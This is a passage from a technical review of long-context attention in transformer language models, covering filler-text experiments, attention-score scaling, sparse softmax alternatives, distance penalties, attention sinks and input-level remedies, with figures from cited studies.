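The losses range from 2.5 to 9.8 points, and with 400 problems the smallest could be noise. On a set of graduate-level science questions, four of the models lost between 0 and 3.6 points, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Most of these losses are much smaller than those of the 2024 models, which were tested at a twentieth of the length, though the tasks differ.

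The filler came before the problem, so it did not move the problem farther from the reading position, and the models had no trouble finding it. Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on easier maths problems and found only brief remarks that the plays used as filler were irrelevant. The filler mainly reduced how long the model kept checking. The model used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after that.

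In another experiment, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from almost complete reasoning and let the model write 64 new ones, with different amounts of Shakespeare in front as filler. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the filler must have made the difference, but it is still unclear how. Replacing the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs gave almost the same accuracy and slightly shorter reasoning, so the subject of the filler seems to matter little here.

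A test that records only accuracy and tail attention would miss this, because accuracy could fall while attention to the problem looked normal. Only the length of the reply would indicate the cause.

### Filler that improves results

Some filler helps. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted a row of repeated symbols, such as slashes, between the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the question. They ran each model five times on 500 maths problems and on the problems of AIME 2024, a hard school competition, and averaged the percentages of correct answers:

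| Model | 500 problems, no symbols | Gain with symbols | AIME, no symbols | Gain with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.9 | +2.0 | 14.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.3 | +2.3 | 23.1 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.7 | +0.4 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 39.5 | +2.6 | 7.8 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8 | +0.3 | 7.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.3 | +0.4 | 17.6 | +5.2 |

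Every model improved on both sets, by 0.2 to 5.2 points. The biggest gains are less certain than they look because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Five runs give 150 answers, so 5.2 points is about eight more correct answers.

In the proposed explanation, the symbols act at first like visible padding. They take a little weight from the real tokens in the first layer and, because they are identical, add nearly the same vector to every output. Shi and colleagues found that this spreads out the values inside the feed-forward step that follows, so fewer of them sit near zero. They suggest that digits, operators and conjunctions benefit most because an unusually large share of their values start near zero. To test the idea, they left out the symbols and directly moved near-zero values further from zero. Accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 72.4% to 73.4% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B (75.0% with symbols)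 and from 43.0% to 45.8% in Llama 3.1 8B (44.9% with symbols). This supports the explanation, although the method has its own settings, which work only in certain ranges.

Filler between the question and the answer could help for a different reason, by giving the model more parallel computation, though no more layers. Each extra token passes through every layer and can attend to the question, and the answer can then attend to it. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Pfau and colleagues (2024) and London and Kanade (2025) replaced meaningful tokens in the training data with filler such as dots, and the models could still solve the questions. London and Kanade also argue that such "pause tokens" enlarge the range of functions a transformer of fixed depth can compute.

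### Why the results differ

The amount of filler is the most obvious difference. Shi and colleagues varied it from 0 to 70 tokens. Accuracy fluctuated above the baseline with short rows of filler and dropped sharply with the longest. The experiments that found large losses used hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens, so the filler lengths tested barely overlap.

The place matters just as much. One model scored as follows with the same kind of symbols in different places:

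| Place of the symbols | 500 problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 72.4 | 23.1 |
| Before the system prompt | 69.6 | 21.1 |
| Between the system prompt and the question | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| A random place in the input | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| The end of the input | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only one place helped. At the end of the input, the model simply went on repeating the symbols.

Whether filler text repeats seems to matter more than whether it is meaningless. Fifty-five copies of the word "he" also raised accuracy, while a random sentence lowered it. A sentence's tokens have varied value vectors and draw uneven attention, so they push the outputs in many directions instead of one. But repeated symbols don't always help. Even with the best length chosen for each symbol, slashes raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 63.6% to 66.8%, while question marks lowered it to 58.2%.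 Choosing the best length on the test problems also inflates the gains. Anyone using the trick should choose the symbol and length on one set of problems and measure the gain on another.

The models also differ in how long they reason. Those in the 2026 tests reason for thousands of tokens, and filler hurts them at least partly by cutting that reasoning short, mainly on medium and hard problems. Most of the models that gained from slashes don't reason at such length, so they had less checking to lose. This difference doesn't easily explain Gemini 2.0's gain on school maths with thousands of whitespace tokens. The whitespace may have prompted it to write out more steps, but Du and colleagues don't test that.

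Training probably explains the sharpest contrast, in which filler between the question and the answer gave zero accuracy in a model that had never learned to use it there, but apparently did no harm in models that had. Text-to-image models that learned to use their padding are a similar case. Training can also reduce the damage from filler, within limits. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, on examples with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front, the fine-tuned model's reasoning was almost as long as it was without them (2,806 tokens against 2,869), while the original model's shrank from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on 500 maths problems still fell by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning, a difference of about four problems.

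## Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on the cause the measurements indicate. For example, scaling up a model's attention scores counteracts dilution but also strengthens any bias toward nearby tokens. The table lists a likely cause and a remedy for each possible test result.

| Result of the tests | Likely cause | Remedy | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding changes the output | Wrong mask, position numbers or reading position | Correct the code | Padded and unpadded runs still differ |
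| The sentence's share falls with length, but its score advantage doesn't | Dilution | Shorter input, larger score scale, or a sparse replacement for softmax | The share rises but answers don't improve, or short inputs get worse |
| The share falls only when similar text is present | Competition | Remove the rival text | Wrong answers still come from rival text |
| The advantage falls with distance in a language model | Position encoding, or few long distances in training | Stretch RoPE's rotations, change the distance penalty, or train on long documents | Changing the distant text still doesn't change the output |
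| The advantage falls with distance in an encoder that reads from [CLS] | Position encoding, or training texts with the answer near the front | Landmark pooling, or fine-tuning on evenly placed answers | Retrieval still drops when the answer is at the end |
| Loss jumps at late positions in a model with learned position vectors | Undertrained positions | Random Padding or longer training texts | The same passage still has a higher loss at late positions |
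| The first token takes much of the attention, but the deciding sentence still affects the answer | Attention sink | Usually none | |

### Raising the scores as the input grows

Multiplying all of a head's scores by a factor that grows with the input length *N* widens the deciding sentence's lead over other tokens. Qwen models have multiplied the scores by ln *N* divided by the logarithm of the training length. Scalable Softmax (SSMax), as *TabICLv2* (2026) describes it, multiplies them by *s* ln *N*, where *s* is learned for each head. Either method adds about one multiplication per query.

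The table shows how several changes affect the head's attention to a 20-token sentence in the 512-token tail, assuming a training length of 4,096 tokens. The head scores each token of the sentence five points above all others.

| Change to the head | Sentence's share at 4,096 tokens | At 32,768 | Whole tail's share at 4,096 | At 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 8% | 49% | 10% |
| Scores × ln *N* / ln 4,096 | 42% | 24% | 49% | 25% |
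| Scores × a factor fitted to this head | 42% | 42% | 49% | 43% |
| Sparse replacement for softmax (1.5-entmax) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The logarithmic rule multiplies the scores by 1.25 at 32,768 tokens, but this head would need a factor of 1.42 to keep its share. The rule restores nearly all the lost share of a head with an advantage of 8, raising it from 65% to 93%, but it raises the share of a head with an advantage of 3 only from 1.2% to 2.5%.

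Scaling also magnifies score differences that favor the wrong tokens. If a rival sentence scores half a point higher than the right one, it gets 1.65 times as much attention before scaling and 1.87 times as much after. An attention sink can also take most of the added attention. If the first token held half the attention at 4,096 tokens, the factor of 1.25 would raise its share at 32,768 from 16% to 60%, but the right sentence's share only from 7% to 10%.

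### How fast the factor must grow

Published theories recommend factors that grow like √(ln *N*), ln *N* or (ln *N*)². Between 4,096 and 32,768 tokens, these rules raise the scores by 12%, 25% and 56%. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how many tokens score close to the best one. Let *K*(*t*) be the number of tokens within *t* points of the highest score, counting the winner. The critical scale is

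$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln K(t)}{t}$$

They prove that a factor far below Λ makes the two largest weights nearly equal, and that a factor far above it gives nearly all the attention to one token. Suppose one token leads 4,095 tied others by 5 points. *K* jumps from 1 to 4,096 at *t* = 5, so Λ is (ln 4,096)/5, or 1.66. The leader gets 3.5% of the attention with a factor of 1, half with 1.66 and 99.9% with 3. As the text grows, Λ grows in proportion to ln *N* if the lead stays at 5, and faster if the lead shrinks.

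Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, treat the keys as random points on a sphere in *d* dimensions and get a different rule, $N^{2/(d-1)}$. Between the two lengths above, the factor would grow by only 7% with 64 dimensions but would nearly triple with 5. The researchers interpret the conflicting rules as evidence that the right rate depends on the geometry of the competing scores.

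The best factor differed from plain ln *N* in both of Hayase and Karakida's experiments. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its 8,192-token training length, perplexity was lowest with ln *N* raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a 124-million-parameter GPT that learned its own factor for each context length, the best-fitting power was 0.4 to 0.5. Trying several factors on the model in question is therefore safer than relying on a formula.

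### A separate factor for each head

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, tested scaling on a 1.1-billion-parameter language model trained on 2,048 tokens. They first applied the same factor to every head, then fitted a separate factor for each of the 704 heads, with all other weights frozen. The fitting used about 0.03% as much text as pretraining. The table gives perplexity on books, where lower is better.

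| Scaling | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 326.9 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 1.2 for every head | 15.0 | 16.0 | 513.7 | over 1,000 |
| 1.5 for every head | 19.0 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 224.1 |
| 1.8 for every head | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 198.8 |
| Per head, fitted at 8,000 tokens | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 721.7 |
| Per head, fitted at the longest length | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |

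A large shared factor damages short inputs, doubling the perplexity at 2,000 tokens in the worst case. Fitting per head avoids much of this.

Heads that already concentrated their attention received larger factors than heads that spread it widely. The earlier arithmetic would suggest the opposite, since a head with a small advantage needs a larger factor to keep its share. But some heads probably spread their attention to gather information from the whole text, and sharpening them would do harm. *AdaRoPE* reports that one head in the first layer of Llama 3 8B attends to the equivalent of a few hundred tokens, a number that grows with the input, while one in a late layer attends to one or two tokens whatever the length.

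*AdaRoPE* therefore learns both the rotation speeds and the score factor for each head. The factor for an input of length *L* is

$$\lambda(L) = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\ln\left(1+\frac{\max(L, L_{\text{ref}})}{L_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right]^{\gamma}$$

where $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are learned per head and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the original context length, below which the factor doesn't change. In its pretrained models, $\gamma$ averaged about 0.1 after the first few layers, which raises the scores by 12% when the input grows to eight times $L_{\text{ref}}$. The method adds roughly 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. *AdaRoPE* reports better results than YaRN, a common method that stretches RoPE's rotations and sharpens the scores by one shared factor, when extending an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to longer inputs.

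Scaling alone doesn't repair a model whose positions have gone out of range. The model in the table has no position encoding, and when Wang and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0.8 to 1.4 on its RoPE counterpart, none extended the usable length. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* reports that, in 100-million-parameter RoPE models run at twice their training length, training with logarithmic scaling lowered the loss from 3.60 to 3.45, while stretching the ordinary model's rotations at test time lowered it to 3.07.

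Correcting for position gives much better results, as in the length comparison described earlier, where logarithmic scaling restored the retrieval of single facts. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tested a hybrid model called HypeNet on finding planted facts. On longer inputs, HypeNet did poorly without scaling, fairly well with a constant factor of 1.5, and best with a factor that grew logarithmically with position.

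### Sparse replacements for softmax

Entmax replaces the exponential in softmax with a threshold, so low-scoring tokens get exactly zero weight. For the version called 1.5-entmax, the weight on a token with score $z_i$ is

$$a_i = \left(\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2}z_i - T,\ 0\right)\right)^2$$

where the threshold *T* takes whatever value makes the weights sum to 1. In the running example, *T* is 2.28, which is above half the score of every ordinary token (0) and below half the score of the sentence's tokens (2.5). The sentence gets all the attention, 5% per token, however much ordinary text surrounds it. An advantage of 0.45 would already be enough.

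The threshold can also remove the right sentence. If a competing sentence of the same length scores half a point higher, the right sentence gets exactly zero weight, whereas softmax would have given it about 60% as much weight as its competitor. A token below the threshold also gets no training signal through that head, because a small change in its score doesn't change the attention weights. The sign of this failure is that the right sentence has zero weight in every head.

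Vasylenko, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained four-layer models on 64-token inputs to look up values by key, then tested them on much longer inputs. Half the heads used ALiBi and half had no position encoding. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Attention function | About 16,000 tokens | About 65,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
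| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| SSMax | 53.4 | 1.0 |
| Entmax | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| Entmax with a learned scale that depends on length | 96.4 | 76.7 |

Giving some tokens exactly zero weight wasn't enough on its own, since plain entmax did worse than softmax at 16,000 tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues argue that the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens as the input grows, so a fixed scale can cut off too many tokens. With RoPE, every method scored below 5% at 256 tokens, which limits the use of entmax in most current models.

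Larger entmax models exist, but converting a trained softmax model to entmax takes more training. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) swapped softmax for entmax in a trained 1-billion-parameter model, which made it worse, and then continued pretraining to adapt it. It used a model without RoPE because RoPE seemed to suit entmax poorly. *EntmaxKV* (2026) reports entmax models that retrieved a passkey perfectly up to about 200,000 tokens, roughly six times their training length. *TabICLv2* objects that softmax alternatives need special implementations and can't use FlashAttention, the standard fast code for attention. Fast entmax code now exists, but a team would have to adopt it throughout its software.

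### Changing how the distance penalty falls off

In a language model, a steeper penalty on distant tokens shifts attention from the beginning of the input to the end. The table shows how much attention the last token would give to the last 512 tokens if the penalty were the only difference between tokens.

| Penalty on a token *d* positions back | Tail's share at 4,096 tokens | At 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
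| None | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 × ln(1 + *d*) | 35% | 12% |
| 1 × ln(1 + *d*) | 77% | 62% |
| 1.5 × ln(1 + *d*) | 98% | 97% |
| *d*/256 (ALiBi's gentlest slope) | 86% | 86% |

A logarithmic penalty with coefficient *c* multiplies the weight of a token at distance *d* by $1/(1+d)^c$. If *c* is above 1, these factors add up to a finite total even for an endless input, so nearby tokens keep a fixed share of the weight. If *c* is 1 or less, the total grows without limit, and the share held by any fixed-length window shrinks toward zero.

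*Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* tested this in 2026 on 30 small language models with 25 or 100 million parameters, trained on inputs of 512 or 1,024 tokens. It changed the penalty only at distances beyond the training length, so the models behaved the same on short inputs. It measured the loss at 8,192 tokens, and also far mass, which is the share of attention that goes to tokens more than one training length back.

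- Stopping the penalty from growing any further raised the loss by 0.039 nats on average.
- Continuing a logarithmic penalty with a coefficient of 1.5 lowered the loss by 0.200. Far mass fell from between 0.36 and 0.63 to between 0.26 and 0.39.
- Adding a linear penalty to plain RoPE models, which had none, lowered the loss by 2.25. Far mass fell from almost 0.9 to 0.03 or less.

The loss moved in the predicted direction in all 30 models, which is good evidence that the far end of the penalty affects loss in models of this size. The second and third changes need no retraining.

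Training experiments on the 25-million-parameter models gave similar results. Holding *c* below 1 gave a loss of 4.005 at 32 times the training length, and holding it above 1 gave 3.430. In the models with *c* held above 1, many heads settled just above 1, where far mass still grows at practical lengths. Requiring *c* to be at least 1.5 lowered the loss to 3.385, and adding ALiBi's linear penalty to RoPE gave 3.355. At the training length, the models' losses differed by at most 0.01.

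The paper's most important caveat for choosing a remedy is that loss on ordinary text rewards a model for ignoring distant context, so a low loss doesn't show that the model can use it. At four times the training length, the 100-million-parameter models with ALiBi's penalty had a far mass of 0.003 and found a planted passkey in only 15% of trials, mostly when it was close to the question. The best design, CABLE, reached 54%. It measures distance with a learned clock that depends on the content, and that clock nearly stopped on the test's repetitive filler, so the filler added little distance. In natural text, CABLE found the facts planted farthest from the question only 5% of the time.

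These penalties would make the problem worse in an encoder that reads from [CLS], because they would further reduce the weight on later tokens. The theory also covers only causal attention. According to the earlier calculation, a larger RoPE base should help such an encoder, but landmark pooling and retraining have better experimental support.

### Sinks and newer attention designs

An attention sink distorts the measurement more often than it causes the problem. Rizwan and colleagues trained the same softmax model with two objectives. The first token got 31.6% of the attention when the loss covered every position and 4.9% when it covered only the answer. Recall was 32.0% and 33.3% respectively, so the sink does not seem to have hurt recall.

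The comparison also included newer designs. A gate multiplies the attention output by a learned number between 0 and 1, so a head with nothing to add can output almost nothing without needing a sink. A hybrid design replaces three of every four attention layers with a simplified version of Kimi K3's linear layers, which keep a fixed-size memory, and gates the remaining attention layers. Attention residuals let each layer choose how much to take from earlier layers. Sink mass, the measure used in the comparison, is the average weight on the first token across all softmax layers, heads and attending tokens after the first.

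| Design | Sink mass, 96 tokens | Sink mass, 768 tokens | Recall, 96 tokens | Recall, 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.316 | 0.126 | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Softmax with gate | 0.261 | 0.103 | 28.1% | 31.8% |
| Hybrid | 0.183 | 0.075 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 0.202 | 0.046 | 5.7% | 7.0% |

A model that returned an arbitrary value it had seen would score 25% on recall, so the hybrids never learned the task. Their low sink mass was also measured in only two of their eight layers, the softmax ones. Rizwan and colleagues call the gate comparison inconclusive because the difference is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Their gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686. They cite Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model, where the average was 0.116 and the gate cut first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. When extended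 to 128,000 tokens, that model scored 58.8 on the long-context benchmark RULER, against 31.7 without the gate.

The paper's title refers to million-token contexts, but its measurements stop at 768 tokens. It concludes that sinks and position bias are separate problems, partly on the claim that the gated model favoured late answers more strongly than the plain one at that length. Its figures by quarter of the input don't support that claim. The plain model's recall was 15.2 points higher in the last quarter than in the first, and the gated model's was only 0.2 points higher.

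Attention residuals look like a poor remedy for now. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) tested them on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B and found a pronounced sink on the first token and substantially lower long-context scores at 12,000 tokens. A modified version largely recovered the original scores.

### When the model can't be changed

Someone who uses a model through an API can still change the input, and deleting text the task doesn't need is the best-supported option. This reduces both dilution and competition. The text has to be removed rather than masked, because masking leaves a gap in the position numbers, which did more damage than visible filler in two of the experiments described earlier.

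Removing related distractors matters most, but removing half of them may barely help. In the softmax example from the section on filler, the deciding sentence gets 3.5% of the attention when all other text consists of distractors. Replacing half of them with neutral text raises this to 6.5%, and replacing 90% raises it to 20%. A search step that keeps only a few passages removes distractors automatically, but it may drop the passage with the answer. Gollapudi and colleagues build a similar step into the model, which scores the documents and keeps a shortlist before it generates an answer.

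The best place for the deciding text depends on the position the model reads from. In an encoder that reads from [CLS], the text should go near the front. Coelho and colleagues found that moving the relevant passage there improved retrieval. In a language model, the usual advice is to put the question last and the deciding text just before it. Rizwan and colleagues' results for their plain model support this at 768 tokens, where recall was 35.8% for answers in the last quarter and 20.6% for those in the first. At the length it was trained on, the same model did better with answers near the beginning. Chroma tested 18 larger models and found that position had no notable effect on finding a single sentence. Moving the text is easy to try, but it may not help.

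Putting the question before the document as well could help for a separate reason. Under a causal mask, document tokens can attend to the question only if it comes first. The experiments discussed here don't measure how much this helps.

Splitting a 32,768-token input into eight separate requests of 4,096 tokens, each with the question, would raise the sentence's share from 8% to 42% in the request that contains it. The model must correctly report finding nothing in the other seven, and a final step has to choose between the answers. Splitting will fail on questions that require combining facts from different pieces. For embedding models, the evidence is a bit stronger. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the effect of an answer's position was less than half as large in documents of up to 512 tokens as in those of 1,536 to 2,048, which favours embedding short pieces separately.

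Repeating the key passage should raise its total attention. A second copy lifts its share from 42% to 59% at 4,096 tokens and from 8% to 15% at 32,768. But when Levy and colleagues used copies of the key paragraphs as filler, accuracy still fell as they added more copies. One extra copy near the question is worth testing, but many copies probably aren't. Repetition also requires knowing which passage matters, and in that case deleting the rest is usually simpler.

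### Measuring again after the change

Fine-tuning with *FocuSFT* raised the share of attention on the context's content from 13.5% to 41.4% in one sample, but this alone doesn't show that the model used the content better or gave better answers. In the distance experiments, attention on distant tokens fell to almost zero in models that still couldn't retrieve distant facts.

After a remedy is applied, the attention from the reading position to the deciding sentence should be measured again on the same inputs, followed by the effect of removing or replacing that sentence. Accuracy should be tested on new questions if the first set was used to help choose the factor or the prompt. Short inputs should also be tested, since sharpening can harm performance on them.

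If the attention share rises but removing the sentence still changes nothing, the extra attention probably went to tokens with short value vectors or to heads that don't affect the answer. If removing the sentence now has an effect but the answers are still wrong, the model is using the sentence and failing at a later step. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, logarithmic scaling restored single-fact retrieval but raised accuracy on chains of variable assignments only from 17% to 19% at 16,000 tokens.
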